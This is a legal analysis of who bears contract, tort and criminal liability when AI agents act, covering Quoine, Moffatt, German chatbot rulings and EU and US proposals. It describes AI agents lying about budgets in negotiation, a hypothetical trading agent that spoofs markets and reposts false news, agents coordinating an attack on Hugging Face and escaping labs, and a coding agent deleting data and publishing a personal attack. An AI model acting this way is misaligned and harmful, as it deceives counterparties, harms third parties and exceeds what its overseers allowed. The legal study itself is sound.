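For actual authority, a court could ask what a reasonable person would have taken the instructions to allow. This test would limit the AI agent's authority without requiring a finding about the software's beliefs. But the analogy with a human agent is incomplete, because an AI agent cannot itself be held liable. A person who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the outsider or the principal, whereas a loss caused by an AI agent always falls on one of the people or companies involved.

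### An agent told to get the best terms

Suppose a manager at a bakery chain tells an AI purchasing agent to "get the best terms" on a year's supply of cartons and sets a limit of $50,000. The supplier's salesperson asks for $46,000. The agent falsely replies that head office has approved no more than $40,000. The salesperson agrees to $40,000.

Under UETA, the bakery has a contract with the supplier even if the bakery's manager has never seen the terms. It is less clear whether she authorised the AI agent's lie. "Get the best terms" could mean bargaining hard but truthfully, or it could include the bluffing that many buyers consider normal. The supplier does not need to settle this, because a principal is generally liable for false statements that a legal agent makes while negotiating with apparent authority. If the AI were a mere tool instead, the bakery would find it even harder to disown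 the statements.

The supplier might be able to cancel the contract without proving that anyone meant to deceive. In American contract law, even an honest misstatement can be grounds for cancelling if it was important enough to lead a reasonable person to agree. But the supplier must also have been justified in relying on it, and experienced salespeople expect buyers to understate what they can pay. The specific claim about head office helps the supplier's case. An invented rival quote would help more, since in 1952 Massachusetts's highest court let a tenant sue a landlord who had made up a competing offer.

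Damages for deceit are harder to get, because they require someone who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The manager knew the real limit but not what the agent had said. The agent had both in its records, but in law a tool cannot know anything. A human buyer who told the same lie would have known both, and the bakery would have been liable for his deceit. The supplier would have a stronger claim if the manager had read the exchange before the deal closed and let the lie stand.

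Suppose the agent tells no lies but exceeds its limit by ordering $60,000 worth of cartons. If the bakery gave the agent a company email address and paid for its earlier orders, the supplier could reasonably believe that the agent had authority, so the bakery would have to pay. The bakery would have a good defence if it had told the supplier about the limit, for example in a signed mandate. An order for $6 million should make any supplier suspicious, and then UNCITRAL's exception for surprises would probably protect the bakery too.

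### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

Sometimes a court does need to know what one side knew when two programs made a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and did about 98% of the market-making on it, constantly offering to buy and sell so that others could trade. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped working properly, and the number of orders on the exchange fell.

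B2C2, another market-maker, had software that always needed a price to work from. The firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had therefore programmed it to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, when there were too few orders. The real rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's system then wrongly calculated that two customers could not repay the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

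Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid for unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party from a contract if the other side knew of its mistake. A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this argument. It thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. That was nearly enough to decide the point, but the majority also considered what B2C2 had known.

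No one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked to the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether, when he set the fallback price, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that. The majority also counted anything he or whoever ran the program learned before the trades. It found that he had set the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 from unexpected events, and that he had not foreseen the chain of failures, so B2C2 won its contract claim.

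Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. B2C2 had itself answered that question the next morning, when Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept the risk of every obvious malfunction. The majority objected that the parties had chosen to trade without a final human check, and that the court should not add one afterwards.

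### When nobody wrote the plan

The majority limited its approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further where a computer might have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose knowledge counts when a program is not deterministic.

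Determinism is probably the wrong test. An operator can make a language model nearly deterministic by removing the randomness from its word choice, but nobody will have written its plans. Boonen's state of mind was useful because he had chosen the number 10 and could explain why, whereas no engineer chose the false budget of $40,000 in the bakery's negotiation.

Suppose the supplier's website quotes $400 for the cartons by mistake, and the bakery's agent accepts within a second. The developer trained the model on many tasks and knew nothing about the cartons. The manager wanted a low price but did not think about misprints. If a court asked the *Quoine* majority's question about either of them, the answer would be no, and the supplier would have to deliver at a hundredth of the intended price. A company could then profit from other people's errors by not thinking about how its agent would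 find them.

The majority considered what people learn later, and this approach is more useful for trained models. If the manager had noticed that her agent kept accepting misprinted prices and had left it running, a court could count that knowledge against the bakery without asking who wrote the plan.

Mance's test also works, because it can be applied without an author. Anyone who saw cartons normally worth $40,000 on sale for $400 would recognise a mistake. However, the test would leave companies less certain that automated deals are final, especially when a price is unusual but not absurd.

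A language model may also leave evidence that Boonen's software could not, such as a log entry where the agent remarks that the price looks like an error and that it should order before the supplier notices. A court that treated the agent like an employee could attribute that knowledge to the bakery, as it would with a human buyer. If the court treated the agent as a tool, the remark would not count as anyone's knowledge, but under Mance's test it would still help to show that the mistake was obvious at the time.

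### Companies and their chatbots

Courts have also attributed software's statements to companies in cases outside contract law. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for people travelling to a funeral. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* reports that the chatbot suggested he could buy a normal ticket and claim the reduced fare after travelling, but linked to a page that contradicted this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him $650.88 in damages, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

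According to the law firm Lerners, the phrase "separate legal entity" is the *Moffatt* tribunal's summary of what Air Canada's argument about its chatbot amounted to, though people often quote it as the airline's own claim. The tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot's statement as Air Canada's own and then found that the airline had made it negligently. *Moffatt* is therefore weaker support for automatic liability than people sometimes suggest, because the airline lost partly for failing to take reasonable care.

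The German courts did not need to find any carelessness. LG München I (2026), a ruling of 28 May, concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publishing business together with the German word for "scam", a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview answered yes and described how the supposed scam worked. It linked the publisher and one of its subsidiaries to unrelated firms, though none of the pages it cited made that link.

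German law normally makes a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has reported an obvious violation. The Munich court held that the overviews were Google's own content because they made new statements. It held Google responsible for them because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence the algorithms. The court also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the false statements. The court interpreted the overviews as a reasonable reader would, regardless of what the speaker intended, which is close to the approach in *Lucy v. Zehmer*.

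The German ruling against Google was an interim injunction, which required no fault and awarded no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes similar rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm under different branches of German law.

The Hamm case (judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW) is closer to the situation of most deployers. A beauty clinic's chatbot falsely told visitors that its two directors were specialists in plastic surgery. The clinic argued that a contractor had built the chatbot, that the material supplied to it contained no such claim, and that no human had decided on the answers. The court held that the chatbot was merely a technical means of communication under the clinic's control.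 It cited as proof that the clinic had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist".

The clinic could fix the error after a complaint, but it may not have been able to predict it. Predictability did not matter in the Hamm case, where the remedy was mainly an order to stop. It would matter more if a court used the same reasoning to decide whether someone was at fault. A word filter would also do little to control an agent that can negotiate, spend money and change its plans. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

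### Several possible principals

*Agents Aren't Agents* objects to treating any one party as the principal. A human legal agent typically takes instructions from one principal, but at least four parties steer an AI agent. One company trains the model, another may host it and add built-in instructions, a software firm may add its own prompts, and the user makes a request. If the bakery's agent lied because the software firm had prompted it to open with a low figure and defend it, and because the model had learned in training that bluffing works, then the manager's instruction would have had the least to do with the lie.

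Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their mistakes. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a strong incentive to replace them with AI.

That is a good reason to hold deployers responsible, but it does not fully answer the objection about who counts as the principal. A better answer is that influencing an agent does not make someone its principal. A human buyer may have learned to bluff at business school or from a previous employer, but no supplier would seek payment from the school or that employer. In the example, the bakery's agent negotiated with the supplier in the bakery's name, for cartons that the bakery would receive. The bakery can try to recover its losses from the software firm under the contract between them. The Hamm court likewise held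 the clinic responsible even though a contractor had configured its chatbot.

Courts do not always attribute software's acts to the party with the most technical control. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping agent as its user's tool even though Perplexity's servers chose each step, whereas a Munich court counted Google's control over the algorithms heavily against it. The difference makes more sense given whom the software was acting for, since Perplexity's agent was shopping for a customer, while Google was answering the public on its own site.

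*Agents Aren't Agents* gives examples with fairly clear roles. If a traveller uses an airline's AI agent to book a flight, the airline is at most the principal and the traveller is the outsider, as in *Moffatt*. If someone has Cursor update their blog, there is no agency relationship, because Cursor works under the user's name. If a literary agency uses AI to pitch a novelist's book to publishers, the agency is the novelist's legal agent. The AI cannot be a subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the novelist and put her interests above the agency's.

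Conflict between the parties who steer an agent is a more serious problem for its user than for outsiders. Visa and OpenAI are building agents that shop for people, and Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility if one buys something the customer does not want. The shop can probably hold the customer to the purchase, because the agent used her name and card. Whether she can recover the money from the provider depends largely on its terms of service, and *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that these can cap liability and rule out class actions.

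Suppose the provider had also told the agent to prefer shops that pay the provider a commission. A human broker who secretly favored shops in this way would breach the duty of loyalty and might have to hand over the commission. The customer could make the same claim against the provider only if a court treated it as her legal agent rather than as the seller of a tool.

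## Liability that turns on fault or intent

Unlike a contract claim, a claim for fraud or market manipulation usually fails unless somebody had a guilty state of mind. An AI agent can do something that would be an intentional wrong if a person did it, even though no person intended it. Gervais and Nay call this the responsibility gap, a term they credit to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in October 2026 that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime for a person, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

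### A trading agent that manipulates a market

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) gives an example from finance. The paper's version has a single designer, but the example works equally well with a separate developer and deployer. An investment fund licenses a trading agent from a software company. The fund's manager connects it to market data, a brokerage account and the fund's social media account, and tells it to maximise profit. Within months the agent is making money. It places many orders and quickly withdraws them, and it reposts news stories, some of them false, before and after it trades. Neither the manager nor the developer can tell what part the reposts play in its strategy. One day a stock the agent often trades crashes within seconds. The agent makes a profit, and other investors sue.

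A human trader who did this deliberately would be spoofing, a form of market manipulation in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders he plans to cancel. But the manager had no such plan. She would not have considered the agent a failure if it had made the same money without manipulation, so by Duff's test she did not aim at manipulation. She was also not virtually certain that the agent would manipulate the market, so she had no oblique intent. The developer knew even less about the trades.

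Intent was easier to prove with older trading programs when somebody had specified the strategy. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the first conviction for spoofing with high-frequency software. The programmer had testified that Michael Coscia asked for programs that would act "like a decoy", whereas nobody made such a request of the fund's agent.

Most proposals for closing the gap would help the investors recover their money but would not give a prosecutor someone who deserves punishment.

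### Opacity and supervision

Bathaee argues that courts infer the intent behind a program from its instructions or its predictable effects, and that a trained network often has neither. Some legal tests depend on whether the defendant intended a particular result, which the fund's manager did not. Others depend on what justified the conduct, such as whether a trade had a legitimate economic reason, and nobody can say whether the agent's cancelled orders had one. American judges have also dismissed manipulation suits at the outset because the plaintiffs did not explain how the defendant's software intentionally affected prices.

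Strict liability, under which a defendant pays regardless of fault, would avoid these problems. Bathaee rejects it as a general rule because a company cannot guard against harm it cannot predict, or easily insure against it, and because only large companies could bear the risk. But the fund could have limited the harm without predicting the agent's strategy, by capping its orders or keeping it off social media. The concern about small companies is more serious, since one crash could bankrupt a start-up.

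He proposes that the legal test should depend on how closely people supervise an AI system and how well they can understand it:

| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | The ordinary tests of intent apply | Was the person justified in relying on it? |
| **Less supervision** | Did the company take care in testing, limiting and monitoring it? | Was it reasonable to deploy it at all? |

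The trading agent is a black box that runs with little supervision. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to let such a system trade and post by itself. If it was unreasonable, the fund would be liable for effects it neither intended nor foresaw. This comes close to the strict liability that Bathaee rejects, but the fund could avoid liability by supervising the agent more closely or choosing one it could understand.

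Judges could not adopt the whole scheme alone, because legislatures have written intent into many statutes. Bathaee accepts that the scheme would require revising a wide range of laws.

### Objective standards for the people involved

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that today's AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. They would hold the people behind an agent to objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would ask only whether those who designed, maintained and deployed the AI took reasonable care. They would keep rules that are already stricter, such as the duty of financial advisers to put their clients first. In their view, a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a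 person with software.

The investors would then have to show that a reasonable fund would have noticed the cancelled orders, or that a reasonable developer would have limited them, but they would not have to prove what the manager wanted.

Ayres and Balkin defend this by arguing that the law considers subjective states of mind mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a prosecution for online threats, the Supreme Court required proof that the speaker had some understanding that his words were threatening. Otherwise, fear of the courts might keep people from saying things that are legal. Software feels no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

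That is true of the software, but the manager bears the liability, and fear of it could deter her from using an agent even for lawful trades. That risk seems worth taking when the penalty is compensation. It is much harder to accept in criminal law, where the same rule would convict her of manipulation for carelessness. In the terms of the Model Penal Code, the required state of mind would fall from purpose to negligence.

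They also suggest that "where necessary" the law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This presumption goes much further than the *Restatement* comment they cite, which treats a result as intended if the actor knows that it is certain or substantially certain. A price crash is a foreseeable consequence of many large trades, so an agent that traded honestly could count as having intended one. A presumption limited to nearly certain results would be closer to oblique intent and easier to defend.

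Human intent still matters in Ayres and Balkin's scheme when someone has it. If a language model invents crimes when asked about a real person, they would treat the model as a badly designed product, not as a careless journalist. But a user who writes a prompt to get defamatory claims about a public figure, whether or not they are true, has the "actual malice" that American libel law requires.

### Five factors for attributing intent

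Gervais and Nay, who would let courts call an AI system's conduct intentional for particular legal purposes, list five factors that support doing so:

| Factor | What supports attributing intent | The trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It chooses its own means without human control at each step | It found its own strategy |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing its objective | It kept seeking profit as the market changed |
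| Induced reliance | Its design predictably makes people trust it | Doubtful, since readers trusted the fund's account and not the agent |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | Neither the manager nor the developer can explain the reposts |
| Deployment context | It operates in a high-risk field or among vulnerable people | Finance is one of their examples |

Four of the five factors favour attributing intent, but an agent that made its profits honestly would get the same score. The factors describe what kind of system it is and where it works, but not what it was trying to do when it cancelled an order. To find that out, a court would need evidence about the orders themselves. In *Coscia*, for example, Bathaee notes an order-to-fill ratio of 1,600%, compared with 91% for other traders.

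Opacity is the strangest item on the list, because not knowing why an agent did something is not evidence that it acted deliberately. Gervais and Nay use opacity better, suggesting that courts could draw adverse inferences against a defendant that controlled a system and cannot explain its behaviour. That would give the fund a reason to keep good records, without treating missing records as evidence of what the agent intended.

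Gervais and Nay argue that a company is criminally at fault when it knowingly takes the risk of deploying a powerful system in a high-risk field without adequate safeguards. In their experiments, negotiating agents invented budget limits without being told to deceive anyone. As such findings accumulate, companies will find it harder to claim ignorance. The doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as having it, could also apply to a fund that refused to run an available test for spoofing.

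The difficulty is deciding how specific a risk the manager must have known about. She surely knew that AI agents can be unpredictable, but that doesn't mean she knew this one might manipulate the market. She was probably not reckless on the day of the crash, but she probably was if her broker had already warned her about the cancelled orders and she had left the agent running.

Proving recklessness would also help the investors, because American courts generally accept it in civil suits for securities fraud. It would not be enough for a private manipulation claim under commodities law, which requires a "conscious object of influencing prices", according to a ruling Bathaee cites.

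Gervais and Nay also suggest offences of endangerment, which punish people for creating an unjustifiable danger even if no harm follows. This would fit the manager's actual choice better than a charge of manipulation. Legislators would have to define the danger narrowly to avoid discouraging much harmless use. Gervais and Nay want criminal law to remain a last resort, with civil liability and regulators handling most cases.

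### Corporate intent as a model

Although a corporation has no mind, courts convict corporations of crimes that require a mental state such as intent or knowledge, usually by attributing an employee's conduct and state of mind to the company. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its staff had granted. Some courts also add together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew, and the appeals court approved the instruction.

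This could matter to the fund, because its employees may together know enough to suspect manipulation even if none of them does alone. The compliance officer may know that the agent cancels most of its orders, a marketing assistant that some of the reposted stories are false, and an analyst that prices move after each repost. But their combined knowledge does not amount to a purpose, and courts have been more reluctant to piece together fraudulent intent in this way.

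Extending the method to the agent's own records would go too far. The law would then treat the fund as knowing everything in the agent's log as soon as the agent wrote it. It would also treat OpenAI as having known about the attack on Hugging Face from its agents' messages, whether or not anyone at OpenAI had read them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a follow-up investigation found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate that attack. A company would have "knowledge" of nearly every wrong its agents committed, so the knowledge requirement would no longer distinguish a dishonest company from an unlucky one.

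The corporate model is more useful for judging decisions by the organisation that deploys an agent. Gervais and Nay compare that organisation with a corporation whose culpability depends on its knowledge and decision-making structures. If the fund's board votes to remove a limit on cancelled orders because the limit costs money, a court can judge that decision without determining the software's intent.

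### Control, authorisation and deviation

Yao looks for fault in the interaction between the user and the agent. The framework uses five considerations that tort lawyers already know: who controlled the conduct, what the user authorised, who relied on whom, what was foreseeable, and where the agent deviated from its assignment. Courts would examine the particular step that caused harm by asking four questions of the interaction log. For the trading agent, the answers might be:

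- *Did a human set an overall objective?* Yes, to maximise profit.
- *Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that objective to the harmful step?* Probably, since moving the price is a way to make a profit.
- *Did the step fall within the agent's permissions?* Yes, because it was free to place orders, cancel them and post.
- *Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?* Yes, because the posts and orders affected other people and had legal consequences.

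Yao would therefore treat the manipulation as an unauthorised means to an authorised end. The closest human comparison is an independent contractor, who chooses how to do the job. The client is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Liability would instead tend to fall on whoever gave the agent such broad abilities without limits or confirmation steps. The fund both used and deployed the agent, so it could still be liable as deployer, along with the developer.

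If the agent had instead used the fund's account to promote a political cause, no chain of subgoals would have linked the posts to profit. Yao compares this to an employee who acts outside the scope of his job. The user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design that let the agent stray so far from its goal.

The contractor comparison is too generous to users because software, unlike a human contractor, cannot be sued. It would be odd for a client who said "maximise profit" to keep the profit while the developer of a general-purpose agent paid for the crash. Yao partly addresses this by counting it against users if they knowingly grant blanket authority.

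If the agent's log contains no stated reason for the reposts, a court may find no chain linking them to the goal of profit. The conduct then looks like drift, and the user is not liable. Users would therefore benefit from agents that record little. Yao would let courts draw an adverse inference from missing records, but against the party that controlled the logging, which may be the developer rather than the user.

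Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Agents would have to get confirmation before high-risk actions, show their sources and uncertainty, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goals, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. The confirmation requirement is impractical for the trading agent's orders, because nobody can approve thousands of them a day. The manager could instead set a maximum share of cancelled orders in advance and approve each post by hand.

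Confirmation works better for rare actions. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly let it blog freely and had not read the post. One request for approval would have taken the operator very little time.

### Making the agent a legal person

Another way to close the gap is to treat the agent itself as the wrongdoer. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons". The criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy has gone further and proposed direct criminal liability for AI systems.

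A court that accepted this could find that the trading agent had manipulated the market and order it to pay. The agent would have no money unless the law required someone to provide it, for example through compulsory insurance. But a legislature could require the fund to carry that insurance without making the agent a person. Without insurance, personhood would leave the investors worse off, because the fund could use an agent with no money to shield itself from their claims.

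Punishing an AI system makes even less sense. Gervais and Nay object that it cannot be shamed or deterred, and that legal personhood could shift blame away from people who still have control. They acknowledge a more modest view, in which a legal person is just a bundle of legal rules, so a legislature could give an agent a duty to pay damages and nothing else. The disagreement is then mostly about whether to call the agent a legal person, but someone must still supply the money for damages.

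The history of nonhuman legal persons, such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, is also a poor guide to what AI personhood would achieve. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that these legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent acts without such an officeholder, and making it a legal person would not create one.

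### Duties on the agent to follow the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that AI agents can have legal duties without being legal persons. They propose that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should have such duties and that developers should design them to refuse illegal orders. Earlier scholars tended to imagine programmers translating a few laws into code. Language models can read laws in ordinary English, so an agent could check its plans against far more of them.

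Unlike the liability rules, this approach aims to prevent the harm directly. A law-following trading agent would consider the ban on spoofing before placing its orders. But the ban depends on intent. Traders often cancel orders for good reasons, but American law forbids placing an order with the intent to cancel it before execution. To obey, the agent must avoid forming such a plan, and its developer must be able to test whether it has formed one, so the developer still has to define an AI agent's intention.

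A legal duty on an agent also means little if breaking it has no consequences, and those would have to fall on the developer or deployer. The duty could still help a court decide whether the developer or deployer was careless. For example, a fund would have trouble justifying its choice of an agent that had not been trained to obey securities law.

### European law

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made part of the claim easier to prove. If a claimant showed that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced an AI system's output and that the output had caused the damage, the court would presume that the breach had caused the output. The defendant could rebut the presumption. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal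 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and completed the withdrawal that October. (Gervais and Nay date the withdrawal to early 2024.)

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, does not require fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including AI systems supplied over the internet. A claimant must prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must take account of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, manufacturers remain liable if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

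Several presumptions help claimants who cannot see inside a system. A court must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required
- the claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.

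None of this would help the investors, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. Only individuals can claim, so a company in PocketOS's position could not use it either. The directive would cover the loss of somebody's family photographs if an agent erased them, but many of the things agents do at work, such as trading, negotiating and managing company data, cause losses that Europeans must still pursue under national laws, often by proving fault.

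### California, Texas and the Garcia case

California's AB 316 has applied since January 2026. According to Yao's summary, it stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. The fund could not defend itself against the investors just by saying that the agent acted on its own, but investors who sued for fraud would still have to prove the state of mind that fraud requires.

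The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, centres on intent. It forbids developing or deploying AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. If a company's hiring agent rejects older applicants because it has learned a bad pattern, the company has not broken this rule. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, instead required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, a duty the company could breach by accident.

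Texas's rule on self-harm would also have done little in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known American case on harm from a chatbot. A fourteen-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after forming an intense attachment to a character on the company's platform. According to Gervais and Nay, his mother mainly argued that the companies had built, without adequate safeguards, a system whose foreseeable behaviour endangered vulnerable users. She did not claim that the chatbot meant to hurt him.

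In May 2025 a federal judge dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed most of the others, including negligence and product liability, to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but it did not establish liability.

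Gervais and Nay see a functional kind of intent in cases like this. They argue that if a company designs a chatbot to maximise the time people spend with it, and the chatbot does so by making lonely users dependent, the dependence is the design working as planned. This is persuasive when the company knew how its design achieved the result, but less so for the trading fund, because "maximise profit" is the goal of nearly every fund and does not imply manipulation.

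### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. That policy depends on whether courts can hold somebody liable, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act imposes liability only for intentional access.

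At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley called for new rules on AI, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Graham reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that Hawley's bill with Chris Murphy to extend the CFAA would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

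That standard would fit the laboratory break-ins much better than current law. A court could decide whether OpenAI had contained its models properly without finding that anyone wanted them to escape. The standard is a reasonable basis for compensation, but if it also applied to criminal convictions, people could go to prison for carelessness, whereas the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness by default.

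Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. An older bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Its grounds for suing include defective design and failure to warn. Federal and state attorneys general and private parties could all sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary.

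The choice between these approaches depends partly on how far care can reduce the risk of harm. Donald Hawthorne, a practising lawyer, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Victims bear the remaining risk under a negligence rule, while under strict liability the developer bears it and can spread the cost through its prices.

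The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, wants strict liability only for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories hold the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift responsibility to smaller companies that cannot test or fix the underlying model. Both points apply on a smaller scale to the trading case, where the investors cannot inspect the model and the fund may have signed away its right to recover losses from the developer.

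But the fund also made choices that the developer could not control. It gave the agent a social media account, told it only to maximise profit and let it run. If only the developer had to pay, the fund would have little reason to be careful. Both companies would have a reason to guard against manipulation if the investors could sue both and a court divided the cost according to what each could have prevented.

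## Evidence from behaviour

Investors who sued over the trading agent's false reposts would need evidence of the reposts' purpose. Neither the manager nor the developer can explain the reposts, so the investors would have to rely on which orders the agent placed, how fast it withdrew them and when it posted. Before a court can infer a purpose from this conduct, someone must find out by experiment what such an agent tends to know and pursue.

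### Persistence and bluffing

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether agents show the signs of intention that courts look for in people. In the first, they told an agent to build a small web server with a login system, then introduced failures. Software it needed was missing, it lacked permission to open files, another program was using its network port, or its configuration became corrupted while it worked. They varied the order and severity of these failures over 50 trials.

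The agent almost never just repeated a command that had failed. It tried other approaches, and sometimes abandoned a whole set of tools and started over in another programming language. It finished more often when all four failures occurred at once than when the failures were mild, apparently because patching could not work and it had to start over. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal in the 50 trials. In several trials that counted as failures, it had written complete code that the sabotaged environment could not run. Gervais and Nay compare these trials with criminal attempts, where a person can intend a crime that circumstances make impossible.

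They treat the absence of goal switching as a strong sign of purpose. But the agent had only one goal, and nothing in the set-up gave it a reason to adopt another. An agent that merely followed instructions would have scored the same. A stricter test would offer an easier task that looked just as good in the final report, or withdraw the instruction halfway through and see whether the agent carried on. Persistence also reveals little about side effects. The PocketOS agent stuck to its staging task too, but the dispute was about what it understood when it deleted the volume.

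In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's instructions were to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code, while the seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in under half the rounds allowed. The agents opened with extreme figures, and they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints. Their instructions did not mention any of these tactics.

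This is better evidence than the first experiment because nobody had told the model to make the misstatements. But the model may have made up a plausible budget simply because buyers usually have one and the instructions didn't include it, much as a model writing a biography may make up a birthplace. To test whether the model was instead trying to affect the price, a researcher could give the buyer a real limit of $50,000 and see whether it states a lower one. The researcher could then tell it that the seller already knows the true limit, so a false figure can no longer affect the price. If the buyer stops giving the false figure, it was probably using it to affect the price. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test relies on the same reasoning. Gervais and Nay do not describe such a comparison.

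With little human steering, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran both experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, including deciding what counted as a changed goal or a misstatement. Gervais and Nay present this as a further example of the gap between human direction and what a system does. They do not name the model they tested, and they describe most of the results in words, so a reader cannot tell how often the agents bluffed. The experiments are more useful for warning companies that a bargaining agent may lie than for proving what any agent intended.

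### How readily people see intent

Adapting to obstacles is also the sort of behaviour that makes people see a mind where there may not be one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites research in which observers attributed agency and intention even to minimal non-human stimuli that behaved in certain ways. It also describes the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which fairly superficial features of a program's language lead users to think it has understanding or intention.

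*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) lists design features that may prompt people to attribute human traits to a chatbot, including names, avatars, emojis and "typing" indicators. These features are not evidence of what the software was trying to do.

Some of the variation in judgments of intent comes from the observer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier work in which people who were told they were the type to end up alone ascribed more mind to AI agents. Two jurors could therefore disagree about whether an agent intended its conduct because of differences between the jurors themselves.

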